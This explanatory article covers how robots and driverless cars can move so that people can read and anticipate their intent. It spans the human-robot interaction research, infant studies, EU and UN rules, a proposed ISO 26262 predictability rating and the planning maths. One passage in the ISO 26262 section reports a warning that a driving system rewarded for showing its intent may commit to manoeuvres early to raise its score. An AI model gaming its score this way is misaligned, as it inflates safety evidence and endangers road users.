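# Legibility and Predictability in Robots and Vehicles That Move Among People

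## What do legibility and predictability mean when a machine moves?

Legibility and predictability are properties of a machine's motion, and both depend on who is watching. The terms belong to human-robot interaction, the research field concerned with how people and robots share work and space. They apply to embodied AI, meaning AI systems that act in the physical world through a body, such as robot arms, wheeled robots in corridors and driverless cars. A machine's intent here means only something practical, such as the object it will grasp or the side on which it will pass someone. People nearby have to infer the intent from the motion or, if they already know the intent, work out what motion to expect.

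A robot is reaching for the right-hand cup of two that stand close together on a table. If its hand moves in a straight line, anyone who knows which cup it is after will see the movement they expected. Someone who doesn't know will learn very little, because most of the same movement would work nearly as well for reaching the left-hand cup. If the hand instead swings out to the right first and comes in from the side, the movement is a bit odd as a way of picking up a cup, but it shows early which cup the robot is after. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses a similar case, with a green object and a red one, to distinguish predictability from legibility, two ideas that roboticists had tended to conflate.

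On their account, legible motion lets an observer who does not know the machine's intent infer it quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the intent would expect. The straight reach is predictable but, with the cups this close, not very legible. Bending the reach makes it more legible but somewhat less predictable. Both properties come in degrees (the sooner the observer gets the right answer, the more legible the motion), and a robot can compute both. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), which compares ways for robots to show where they are going, still starts from these definitions.

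Most robots are not programmed to move legibly or predictably. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues call this kind of motion purely functional, meaning the planner looks for a way to reach the goal without hitting anything, regardless of how the motion looks to a person. That is fine for an industrial arm packing parts by itself.

Functional motion is often a straight reach, but it doesn't have to be. A robot has its own joints, limits and protrusions, and the best path given those can look like a pointless detour. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example on a grid, where a robot avoids the direct route because its outstretched arm might hit a wall. An observer who hasn't thought about the arm just sees a robot going the long way round. Functional motion can therefore be both illegible and unpredictable.

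The robots RHINO and MINERVA, which guided museum visitors in Bonn and Washington in the late 1990s, are an early case of functional motion among the public. Their navigation software treated people as obstacles that move but do not react. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a practical way to avoid collisions, but notes that robots built like this tend to get in people's way. Sometimes they also fall into a "reciprocal dance" with a person. The robot fails to predict where the person is going and makes a move that surprises them, the person reacts in a way the robot also fails to predict, and the two briefly shuffle from side to side.

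### Two inferences, in opposite directions

Both definitions rest on inferences people make about each other all day. *'Obsessed with goals'* (Csibra and Gergely, 2007) illustrates them with coffee. If you see a friend putting ground coffee into a machine, you infer her goal from her action and conclude that there will soon be a cup of coffee. If she has instead told you that she is making coffee, you can use the goal to predict the steps, such as getting water and heating it. People go back and forth between these inferences. If the friend you thought was making coffee reaches for the tea bags, you change your mind about her goal and expect different steps.

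Dragan and Srinivasa matched one property of robot motion to each direction of inference. Legible motion helps an observer infer the goal from the action, while predictable motion matches the action an observer would infer from the goal.

Both inferences are harder than they feel. Someone pouring water from a bottle into a cup could be filling the cup, emptying the bottle, cooling the cup or measuring the water, and you can't tell which from the pouring alone. Predicting an action from a goal is also hard. A friend who wants coffee could in principle begin by planting a coffee bush in the garden. You never consider this, so something must have ruled it out. Csibra and Gergely call these inverse problems, meaning that the available information does not determine an answer and the solver has to add an assumption.

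They think both inferences depend largely on the principle of rational action, which says that actions serve to bring about goals by the most efficient means available. Gergely and Csibra had stated it earlier, in *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003). An observer who assumes this can infer a goal from an action by asking which outcome the action would produce efficiently, and can predict an action from a goal by asking what would be efficient given the walls, tables and other obstacles in the way.

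This principle matters particularly for robots because people's other ways of reading behaviour work less well on them. People remember what an action led to last time, and they imagine what they would be trying to do if they were moving that way. Memory doesn't help with a movement they have never seen. Imagining yourself in the other's place works because the other has a body and habits like yours, and Csibra and Gergely point out that this breaks down for a non-human actor. A person meeting a delivery robot for the first time can therefore make little use of either method, but can still interpret its movement, at least roughly, by judging how efficient it is.

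It also starts very early in life. In the standard test, introduced in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995), infants watch a figure jump over a barrier and stop beside another figure. The experimenters then remove the barrier. Infants stare longer if the figure keeps jumping than if it goes straight across, which suggests that they saw the jump as a way to reach the other figure. If they had merely got used to the jumping, they should have expected more of it. *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* later found the same pattern with a needless detour.

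Whether infants attribute a goal to a moving thing seems to depend little on what the thing is. Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological understanding of actions*, list hands, puppets, robots, boxes, balls and flat animated shapes among the things to which infants attribute goals. They argue that infants don't need to believe the thing has a mind and only have to relate its movement to an end state and to the surroundings. This is convenient for robotics because it means a person can read a machine's motion as goal-directed without holding any view about what goes on inside it.

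Infants judge efficiency by more than distance. They also count an action with fewer steps as more efficient, and they do not think a shorter route is better if it means squeezing through a narrow gap. A more serious problem for robots is that the efficiency principle is only an assumption, and it fails when the observer is wrong about what the actor can do. Most people know very little about what is easy or hard for a given robot. Predictability therefore depends on efficiency as the observer sees it. An engineer who knows that a certain elbow joint is stiff may find a motion predictable when it confuses everyone else.

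In the example of the two cups, the straight reach is an efficient start toward either cup, so an observer reasoning from action to goal can't tell which one the robot is reaching for. The bent reach is slightly inefficient if the goal is the right-hand cup and very inefficient if it is the left-hand one. The observer infers the goal for which the motion is more efficient, which is the right-hand cup.

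### Why predictable motion was supposed to be enough

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that legibility and predictability are fundamentally different properties that often contradict each other. They were rejecting the usual view in robotics until then, which was that legibility followed more or less automatically from predictability because people would understand what a robot was doing if it moved as they expected. Dragan and Srinivasa find this assumption in work by Beetz, Alami and Kruse, each with colleagues, between 2006 and 2012.

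Handwriting is an everyday example of the difference between legibility and predictability. When you write a note for somebody else, you form the letters carefully so that they can read it. In a diary you write only for yourself, so you make as little effort as possible and scrawl. A friend who opened the diary would expect the scrawl and be surprised to find your best handwriting. The scrawl is predictable, but that doesn't make it as legible as the careful writing in the note.

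The older view still holds when only one goal could explain the motion. If there is a single cup on the table, a straight reach for it is the most predictable motion and also reveals the goal at once. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, give a case from navigation. A robot in a corridor can be heading for one end or the other, and an efficient path to one end leads away from the other, so the most predictable motion is also the most legible. But a person walking toward the robot mostly doesn't care which end it is going to. They want to know whether it will pass on the left or the right, and they can't tell that from a robot moving predictably down the middle of the corridor. Motion is legible with respect to a particular question, and it is easy to design a robot whose motion is legible about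 something people don't need to know.

Researchers do not all use these terms in the same way. Chakraborti and colleagues complained in 2018 that "legible", "predictable", "explicable" and "transparent" were being used in overlapping and sometimes conflicting senses, and they proposed separate definitions. They call a plan explicable if it is close to what the observer expects given a known goal, which is roughly what Dragan and Srinivasa mean by predictable. They keep "predictable" for plans that leave little doubt about which course the machine is taking toward the goal. A plan can be explicable without being predictable in this sense. If a robot has to get to the far side of a table and the ways round it are equally short, either way would match what people expect, but nobody can tell which it will choose before it sets off. Researchers more often use "predictable" in Dragan and Srinivasa's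 sense, to describe motion that matches the observer's expectations.

### Who is watching, and what they already know

*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers and sorted the people in them by how closely they were involved with the robot. The scheme is useful mainly because it shows that people start with different knowledge.

A collaborator works with the robot on the same task at the same time. If the robot is handing over a tool, the collaborator has to anticipate where the tool will be and when. This requires both inferences, first which object the robot is going for and then how its hand will get there. Someone doing a separate job next to the robot has a simpler problem. They need to know which part the robot will take from a shared bin and to keep clear of the arm.

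A supervisor oversees the robot and must be ready to step in. Pascher and colleagues call this person an "observer", but elsewhere in the field that word covers anyone who watches. The supervisor often knows the goal, perhaps because they set it. Predictability then matters more than legibility, because the supervisor is looking for the moment when the motion stops matching the task. That moment is hard to spot if the robot often moves strangely for good reasons.

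Bystanders don't share the robot's task or purpose. They happen to be in the same space and may not know what the robot is for. Goyal and colleagues add that a pedestrian is walking as well as observing, changes course in response to the robot, and may be looking at a phone. Pedestrians need to know how they and the robot will get past each other. Supervisors appear in 47 of the 77 papers and bystanders in only 17, a balance that seems poorly suited to a world with robots in public places. Part of the gap may come from leaving out research on automated vehicles, where pedestrians are an obvious concern.

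The same decision explains why the scheme leaves out passengers. Someone riding in a driverless car has usually chosen the destination, so they don't need to infer the goal of the whole trip. For them, what matters at that level is predictability, such as whether they can tell if the car will brake now or take a gap in traffic. But the trip also contains smaller goals, which the passenger may still have to infer from the car's actions. When the car slows down on an empty street, the passenger wonders whether it is about to pull over or has seen something.

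Legibility also depends on where each of these people is watching from. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa note in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods implicitly assumed an observer who sees the robot's full position at every moment. The bend in the reach is obvious from above, but someone sitting at the right-hand end of the table, with the hand swinging toward them, may find it hard to make out.

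### Explanations, signals and doing the job properly

A robot that can report afterwards why it went left offers an explanation, which can help someone find out what went wrong. Legibility is different because it has to help a pedestrian pick a side before the robot goes by. Chakraborti and colleagues similarly argue that legibility is most useful while the action is still under way, since the result usually shows what the goal was.

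Lights, displays and spoken announcements arrive in time and can make intent clear, but they are additions to the motion, not properties of it. How much to rely on them is debated. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, argue that motion should convey most of a machine's intent and that signals should clear up any remaining ambiguity, not make up for unreadable motion. This is more a design position than a finding, though it fits the fact that people read movement as goal-directed with or without an added light.

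Legibility and predictability are separate from how well a machine does its job. Pagliarani and colleagues describe an assistive arm that carries out its task correctly but leaves the person unsure whether it will hand over the cup or set it down. Another arm could make clear from its first movement which cup it is reaching for, and then drop it. Neither property guarantees safety, since a robot can move exactly as everyone expected and still hit someone too hard. Whether readable motion leads people to rely on a machine about as much as it deserves, which researchers call trust calibration, is also a separate question.

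## Why ask for predictability if the machine already avoids harm?

Manufacturers can build a robot that brakes in time for everyone who crosses its path without considering how its motion looks. If it works for years without hurting anybody, it isn't obvious what is missing. Some researchers hold that people's ability to anticipate a machine should be a design goal that engineers specify and test separately from collision avoidance. The opposing view is that anticipation is useful only so far as it prevents harm, and that engineers should measure harm instead.

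### Reasons to want machines that people can anticipate

People also help avoid collisions. Suppose a robot arm packs boxes beside a worker and slows when its camera detects a hand nearby. If a stack of boxes blocks the camera's view, the worker can still pull their hand back before the arm arrives if its motion shows where it is heading. Pagliarani and colleagues list several ways this kind of active protection can fail, including losing sight of the person, predicting their movement wrongly and reacting too late. They add that unclear operating modes can increase the risk by leading people to put their hands in the wrong place or step into the workspace at the wrong moment.

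A clean safety record proves less about a robot if people have been getting out of its way, as they may have been, and a count of collisions can't show how much they helped. That has to be measured separately, and it must depend a lot on speed, since nobody can dodge an arm that crosses the workspace in a fifth of a second, however readable its path.

Working together also requires knowing early what a partner is about to do. Pagliarani and colleagues discuss a humanoid robot with soft arms that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. The patient needs to recognise where the cup will arrive, when, and whose turn it is to move. A patient who recognises this late will reach late, and by then the robot may be doing something else. Avoiding contact would not help, because the task is to bring two hands to the same cup. A robot built only to avoid people may stop or back away so often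 that nobody can work with it. Even a pause can be a problem, because the robot might be giving way, planning a new route or breaking down, and its partner should respond differently to each. If experiments show that readable motion makes joint work faster or smoother, that is a reason to want it even in a robot too weak to hurt anyone.

A person supervising a machine can stop a mistake only if they recognize it in time. Suppose a technician has told a laboratory robot to clear a bench of dirty glassware, and the robot starts reaching for a beaker that holds a week's work. The reach takes two seconds, and the technician needs one second to notice the mistake and press the stop button. If the motion clearly points to the beaker after half a second, the technician can stop the robot with half a second to spare. But if a dirty flask stands next to the beaker, and the robot could be reaching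 for either one during the first second and a half, the technician will stop it too late. Collision avoidance doesn't prevent this mistake, because the robot can pick up the wrong object without hitting anything.

That argument assumes the supervisor is watching and would step in, but people are often bad at both. Pagliarani and colleagues count it against a robot if someone has to watch it continuously, even if it is safe and does its job well. Ideally, readable motion would let a supervisor look up occasionally and quickly see whether things are going as they should. Studies would again be needed to tell whether it does that or just makes supervisors relax.

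Bystanders never agreed to take part in a robot's work. Suppose a delivery robot meets a woman with a pushchair on a narrow pavement. It slows, edges left, stops and edges right. She can't tell what it will do next, so she waits, then steps into the road to get round it. The robot completes its delivery without touching anyone, but it has delayed her and put her at some risk for a delivery she didn't order.

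This argument is mainly a moral one. It depends on the idea that people who benefit from a machine should not shift its burdens onto people who had no say in it. Pedestrians also confuse each other without asking for consent, but they are in the same position and share the trouble about equally, which isn't true of a pedestrian and a company with thousands of robots. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, point out another difference. Human drivers settle small conflicts of interest case by case, while the makers of automated vehicles have to settle them systematically for every vehicle. A single design decision about who gives way then applies on every street where the vehicles run. Researchers can count how often bystanders are confused or delayed, but how much confusion and delay a company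 may impose on them is a moral question.

### The trustworthy physical AI framework

Pagliarani and colleagues combined these concerns in an October 2026 framework for what they call trustworthy physical AI. They distinguish trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the machine. A robot is trustworthy to the extent that its body, behaviour and signals lead users and bystanders to rely on it appropriately.

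The framework has three requirements. Safety means keeping physical risk within limits that suit the task and the person, and recovering safely when something goes wrong. Behavioural intelligibility combines predictability and legibility. Perceptual alignment means people form an accurate idea of what the robot can and can't do. Anyone who claims a robot is trustworthy should have evidence for all three in the setting where it will work. The results should not be combined into a single score, so a manufacturer can't make up for confusing motion by fitting a softer arm.

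A robot can be safe without being intelligible, and the reverse is also true. A mobile robot may always stop in time for people yet give no sign of whether it is going to yield. A humanoid may keep its forces low while it looks at one person and reaches toward another, so that neither person knows which of them it is dealing with. A fully predictable arm can still injure someone if it is heavy and fast. Softness guarantees neither property, because a soft arm can store energy like a spring and release it in a harmful, unexpected recoil.

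A test of one property therefore can't stand in for a test of the other. The claim that a robot needs both doesn't follow, and Pagliarani and colleagues openly present it as their position. They offer the framework as a research agenda and have not tested whether people rely more appropriately on robots that meet all three requirements.

The requirements are also not equally firm. In the hospital example, the designers should tune the robot to favour predictable motion when it is uncertain how people will move, and to favour things like speed when people are far enough away and their movements are clear. So even in this framework engineers may trade some predictability for performance, but the safety limits stay in place throughout.

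### Reasons to treat anticipation as only a means

Suppose a city must choose between two fleets of driverless cars. Pedestrians often misread the cars in the first fleet, which injure somebody every ten million miles. The cars in the second are easy to read but injure somebody every five million miles. Most people would choose the fleet with fewer injuries, which suggests that injuries are what they care about. If readable motion prevents injuries, the injury figures already reflect that. If it also saves time or spares people stress, the city can measure those benefits too. On this view, a separate requirement for readable motion counts the same benefits twice and might push engineers to accept worse results to make motion look clearer.

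This is probably right about what matters in the end, but it doesn't settle what engineers should have to test. Brake lights matter because they prevent crashes, yet regulators require them on every car and don't let manufacturers omit them in exchange for better brakes. One good reason is that a means of preventing harm can be much easier to test than the reduction in harm itself. Serious injuries are rare, so showing that one car causes fewer than another takes an enormous number of miles, while researchers can find out in an afternoon whether pedestrians can tell that a car is about to stop. A separate requirement for predictability can therefore make sense even if anticipation has no value in itself, but it needs evidence that predictability reduces harm. If cars that people read well in tests turned out to cause just as many injuries and near misses as other cars, the safety argument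 for readable motion would be very weak.

The argument about bystanders is harder to fit into this comparison of losses and gains. A critic can weigh the woman's lost time against the customer's convenience. She objects that somebody else's convenience should not justify her loss at all, and more data will not resolve that disagreement.

Another objection is that a machine that predicts people well can do the adapting itself. A driverless car has sensors on every side and does not get distracted. A pedestrian who is a small child, blind, or looking at a phone will not read the car's motion, however clear it is. It seems safer and fairer for the car to predict what the pedestrian will do and leave room.

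What people do depends on what they expect the car to do. A pedestrian at the kerb will step out if she thinks the car is stopping and wait if she thinks it isn't. If its motion leaves her unsure, she may do either, and better sensors can't detect a decision she hasn't made yet. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) note in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that when a vehicle brakes inconsistently or doesn't yield where people expect it to, others may hesitate or react unpredictably, even if the vehicle has obeyed every traffic rule. So a car that is easier to read should also make pedestrians easier to predict. A car that keeps revising its plan to suit each new prediction can make things worse, because it is harder to read than one that keeps to one plan.

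The objection is still a good one where a machine can keep its distance. Nobody needs to understand a robot that crosses a warehouse aisle when the nearest person is fifty metres away. The objection also weakens the argument that people are needed as a backup, and weakens it more as prediction improves. How well machines predict in fog or in a crowd is an empirical question. Whether people and machines tend to fail at the same moments is another, and it matters because a backup that fails together with the main system is of little use. But none of this helps the technician in the laboratory, because a robot can predict her movements perfectly and still be reaching for the wrong beaker.

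Finally, a machine can be predictable and still behave badly. If a driver never stops at a certain crossing, the neighbours learn within a week to stay on the kerb. Everyone would soon step aside for a delivery robot that never gives way. Its manufacturer could then report excellent predictability and no collisions, even though other people were doing all the work of avoiding the robot.

This shows that predictability can't be the only requirement, and the framework already has a separate one for safety. It also shows a gap in the argument about bystanders. According to that argument, people are both confused and made to yield. Predictability addresses only the confusion, so dividing the yielding fairly needs a separate rule. Even so, a driver who stops nine times out of ten may be more dangerous than one who never stops, because people come to expect the first driver to stop.

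The objection also applies if designers define predictable driving as driving like everybody else. Shinde and colleagues warn that recordings of human drivers may contain unsafe habits, and they don't ask automated vehicles to imitate the average driver. If a car brakes hard for a pedestrian the driver behind can't see, it will surprise that driver, but braking is still correct. Shinde and colleagues therefore treat a departure from expected motion as needing an explanation, but not automatically as a fault.

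### The duty in European machinery law

The closest thing to a legal duty is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. Its Annex III contains health and safety requirements that manufacturers must meet. Section 1.1.6 deals with machines whose behaviour or logic is meant to evolve by itself, fully or partly, and which operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, the manufacturer must adapt such a machine to respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or body movement. The machine must also "communicate its planned actions (such as what it is going to do and why)" in a way that operators can understand. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date that EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirmed in August 2026. (Some pages still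 give 14 January, which a later correction replaced.)

The duty is strongly worded, but it covers only operators, whom the regulation defines as those who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. That excludes the woman with the pushchair. The duty also appears under ergonomics, where the stated aim is to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress, rather than among the rules on moving parts. It does not specify how the machine must communicate, so a manufacturer might well satisfy it with a screen on a robot whose motion nobody can read.

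Elsewhere, Annex III uses a broader term, "exposed person", for anyone in a zone where a machine puts them at risk. If the operator can't check that the zone is empty before starting the machine, and the controls don't block starting while someone is inside, the machine must first give a warning by sound or light. Exposed persons must then have time to leave or prevent the start. The law therefore already applies the argument that people can only get out of the way of what they foresee, but only to the moment a machine starts.

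The regulation also requires manufacturers to limit the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause, and to adapt their measures to spaces that people and machines share without working together. It seems reasonable to read this as covering a robot that alarms people by moving erratically, though the text doesn't mention anticipation. Under the ergonomic rules, manufacturers must also avoid monitoring that requires long concentration, which could matter for people who supervise machines. These requirements largely don't apply to driverless cars, because the regulation excludes motor vehicles covered by EU vehicle-approval law.

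In July 2026 the European Union decided to move its requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act, its general law on AI, to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to write them into Annex III of that regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The explanatory part of the amending law lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the AI Act's requirements address. That phrase appears to refer to AI systems that behave erratically, which is a different problem from motion that bystanders can't read, because a consistent model can still move a robot in ways that make sense only to its engineers.

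### Robot standards and the UN driving rules

Technical standards for robots have concentrated on distance and force. The current edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, dates from 2025. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, it now includes three ways for people and robots to work together. A person can guide the robot by hand, the robot can adjust its speed and its distance from the person, or the system can limit the robot's power and force so that contact does not injure the person. None of these methods requires the person to be able to anticipate what the robot will do on its own. The main changes listed in ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* include a test for the maximum force of certain robots and new cybersecurity requirements.

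The standard also isn't meant for robots among the public. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes service robots and consumer products that the public can access, and its second part excludes places open to the public or to adults who don't work there. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, and ISO has been working on a separate standard for robots that have to balance actively, as most humanoids do.

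UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that a UN forum on vehicle standards had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June. They set common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. One of the regulations covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as UN Regulation No. 185.

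The draft of that regulation had a paragraph on unreasonable disruption of traffic, which is close to the complaint about making other people yield. Drafters revised the guidance on it in May 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they wanted to clarify that a vehicle may still interact normally with traffic, for example by using an on-ramp, even if that technically requires something of other road users. This is sensible, since cars sometimes have to make others slow down to join a motorway. But the paragraph concerns how much a vehicle may burden others, and a vehicle can confuse people without delaying them.

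The rules do require that the vehicle's own users get clear guidance on how the system works and what its limits are, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations. The federation adds that people still need to think about how automated vehicles will interact with conventional ones. The UN working group can discuss this when it meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs lists interactions with other road users on its agenda.

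The older idea of roadmanship comes closer to a duty to be predictable. It emphasises driving as a competent and careful human would, in ways that others can anticipate, but Suryana and colleagues describe it as less formal than regulatory guidelines. UN guidelines from 2023 use models of such a "competent and careful" driver as a benchmark. When another car cuts in front of an automated vehicle, for instance, the guidelines compare the vehicle with the model on measures such as following distance and the time left before a collision. These measures show whether the vehicle kept enough room, but not whether the other driver could tell what the vehicle was going to do.

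Suryana and colleagues also point out that the benchmark covers situations in which everyone gains from the vehicle's caution. They gave 18 experts a harder case, in which a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid double line. Its passenger will be on time for an important meeting if the car keeps its current speed. The opposite lane is empty, but overtaking means crossing the line. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about obeying the rules. That flexibility may be reasonable, but if an automated vehicle sometimes crosses a solid line for good reasons, the cyclist and everyone else outside the car can no longer rely on the traffic rules to predict what it will do.

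### Extending ISO 26262 to people outside the car

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how controllable it is. These ratings together determine how strict the development requirements are. Controllability is the chance that the driver reacts in time to prevent the harm, and it is rated from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). For example, if a fault makes a car pull to the left, the driver may be able to steer against it. In a driverless car, engineers have no driver's reactions to rate.

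In June 2026 Shinde and colleagues proposed filling this gap with two new ratings. Transferability is how reliably the vehicle can switch to a backup system that brings it to a safe state in time. Predictability is how well affected road users can anticipate what the vehicle is about to do "before they must commit to their own response". They deliberately define predictability more broadly than Dragan and Srinivasa do, to include legibility. Under this proposal, people outside the vehicle take over part of the role that the standard gave to the driver.

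The definition requires a machine to make its intent clear in time for people to respond. Suppose a pedestrian must decide whether to cross three seconds after noticing a car, and needs one second to respond to what she sees. The car's intent must then be clear to her within two seconds. If it takes her two and a half seconds to tell that the car will stop, the car fails the test, even if it stops smoothly well before the crossing.

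Engineers would check four things: how closely the vehicle's motion matches what people expect in that setting, how clearly it shows which manoeuvre is coming, whether signals such as indicators agree with the motion, and how many sudden movements have no visible or otherwise validated explanation. The worst result sets the class, from P0, where all are within bounds, to P3, where one fails systematically or several fail together. The bounds depend on the situation and on who is watching, since a truck at roadworks and a robotaxi at a crossing face different people with different amounts of time.

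The proposal then combines this class with the rating T for the backup system, which runs from 0 (best) to 3 (worst):

C = min(3, T + penalty)

The penalty is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2, and 2 for P3. A vehicle that people systematically can't anticipate but that has a perfect backup system gets 0 + 2, or C2. A vehicle that everyone can anticipate but that has no working backup gets C3, the worst class. Good backup can partly make up for poor predictability, but not the other way around.

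Shinde and colleagues justify this with the quality of the evidence. Engineers can test a backup system by deliberately causing faults, whereas evidence about what people anticipate depends on the people and is less certain. That is a fair reason to be cautious about predictability scores, but not to think predictability matters less. Shinde and colleagues call the formula illustrative and offer alternatives, including one in which the worse of the two ratings decides. Under that rule, the car with the perfect backup would get C3 as well.

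They also warn against training a vehicle on the same score that is later used as evidence of its safety. A driving system rewarded for making its intent clear may learn to commit to a manoeuvre very early, which raises its score but makes the manoeuvre hard to abandon when circumstances change. Catching this would require an independent check of how the vehicle behaves. A manufacturer is also not allowed to count the same feature twice, first to lower the risk rating and then as a measure against that risk.

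For now this is a research proposal. Three of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, but they write in their own names. The new ratings would supplement the existing controllability rating. Nobody has yet calibrated the thresholds against data on hazardous events. The proposal also keeps the standard's focus on injury. A hazard in the lowest severity class stays exempt from the stricter requirements however badly the vehicle scores on predictability, so those requirements would not apply to a car that merely left pedestrians confused and waiting at the kerb.

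## How does a robot compute motion that people can read?

To move readably, a robot must calculate what a person watching it will infer. Dragan and colleagues published a way to do this in March 2013, and motion planners from 2026 still use it with small changes. The method expresses the principle of rational action mathematically. The robot calculates how efficient its movement would look for each goal it might have, then chooses a path that looks reasonable for its real goal and wasteful for the others.

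### What the observer expects

The calculation starts with a cost function, written C, which gives every possible motion a number. The lower the number, the more efficient the motion looks to the observer, and the more they expect it. A motion here means a full trajectory, the robot's position at every moment from its start S to its goal G. The simplest cost is the length of the path. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly used another one, half the squared speed added up over the whole motion:

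C = ½ ∫ (speed)² dt

The motion that minimizes this cost function is a straight line at constant speed. Bends add distance, and because the function squares the speed, a burst of speed adds more to the total than the slower stretches subtract.

C measures how efficient a motion looks to the observer, which may differ from how efficient it is for the robot. The most predictable motion from S to G is the one with the lowest C. When C is simple, engineers can derive a formula for that motion. Otherwise the robot starts with some trajectory and repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that lowers C fastest, a method called gradient descent. Obstacles make this harder because they add a term to C that rises near them, and the search can get stuck on a path that has a lower C than similar paths but a higher C than, for example, a path round the other side of a vase.

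Dragan and Srinivasa score a motion's predictability as e^(−C), where C is its cost. The score is 1 at zero cost and falls towards 0 as the cost rises. It is only useful for comparing motions toward the same goal, because a long straight reach scores worse than a short one even if it is the only motion anyone would expect. Pagliarani and colleagues instead take the logarithm of how likely people would find the motion given its goal, averaged over the motion's steps.

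The exponential also has a second job. An observer who expects a straight reach won't be astonished by a slightly curved one, so the model has to give every trajectory some probability. Dragan, in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, a doctoral thesis, derives that probability from very little. Suppose we know only what cost the observer expects on average. Many probability distributions have that average, and the thesis picks the one with maximum entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond it. The result is

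P(motion) ∝ exp(−C / λ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Every additional λ of cost makes a motion about 2.7 times less likely, so a small λ describes a strict observer. Dragan folds this constant into C. Goyal and colleagues keep it separate and treat it as a measure of inattention. As λ approaches zero, the observer becomes certain that the robot has whichever goal its motion suits best. As λ grows without limit, the observer considers every goal equally likely whatever the robot does.

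### From the motion to the goal

Suppose the observer has watched the robot move from S to its current position Q. They want to know which goal it has, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each one:

P(G | motion so far) ∝ P(motion so far | G) × P(G)

P(G) is the prior probability, or how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved. Without other information, all goals get the same prior. The robot calculates the right-hand side for each goal and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

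The harder term is P(motion so far | G), the chance that a robot heading for G would have begun like this. To find it, take all the trajectories from S to G, weight each by its probability, and ask what share of them begin with the piece the observer saw. If the cost of a trajectory is the sum of the costs of its pieces, and C already includes λ, that share is

exp(−C(so far)) × [sum of exp(−C) over all ways from Q to G] / [sum of exp(−C) over all ways from S to G]

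Both sums run over infinitely many trajectories. A computer can work them out for a simple robot, but for an arm with many joints that takes too long. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore use Laplace's method. Because exp(−C) shrinks so fast, most of each sum comes from trajectories close to the cheapest one. They replace the sum with the value for the cheapest trajectory, multiplied by a factor that depends on how steeply the cost rises around it. If C is quadratic, like the squared-speed cost, this factor is the same for every goal and drops out. What remains is

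P(G | motion so far) ∝ [exp(−C(so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] × P(G)

V_G(Q) is the minimum cost of reaching G from the current position, and V_G(S) is the minimum cost of reaching G from the start.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of detours. If the robot is going to G, C(so far) + V_G(Q) is the lowest total cost the trip can now have, and V_G(S) is the lowest it could have had from the start. The difference is the size of the detour, and G becomes exponentially less likely as the detour grows.

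C(so far) is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the robot divides by the total. Only the start and the current position matter. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, proved that in path planning these probabilities don't depend on the agent's past behaviour. According to the model, then, an observer draws the same conclusion from a robot that came straight to a spot and from one that first wandered round the room. That saves a lot of computation, but it seems wrong as a description of people, and it turns out to matter. (The cancellation fails if the observer expects a different cost function for each goal, which Dragan's version allows.)

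### Two cups in numbers

The robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and is reaching for the right-hand of two cups, which are at A = (−1, 4) and B = (1, 4), with one unit equal to ten centimetres. C is the length of the path, λ is 1 and the two priors are equal. Path length isn't quadratic, so the formula is only an approximation here. Both cups are √17, or about 4.12, units from the start, so V_A(S) and V_B(S) also cancel, and only the distances from the hand to the cups are left.

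On the straight path, the hand is at (0.25, 1) a quarter of the way along. Cup B is 3.09 away and cup A is 3.25 away, so

P(B) = exp(−3.09) / (exp(−3.09) + exp(−3.25)) ≈ 0.54

which is hardly better than a coin toss.

In the second case, the hand moves diagonally to (1, 1), then straight ahead to B. At (1, 1), it is 3.00 from cup B and 3.61 from cup A, so P(B) ≈ 0.65. The whole path is 4.41 long, about 7% longer than the straight one. P(B) is higher than in the first case partly because the hand has travelled further. After the same distance, it is at about (0.73, 0.73), where P(B) is 0.60.

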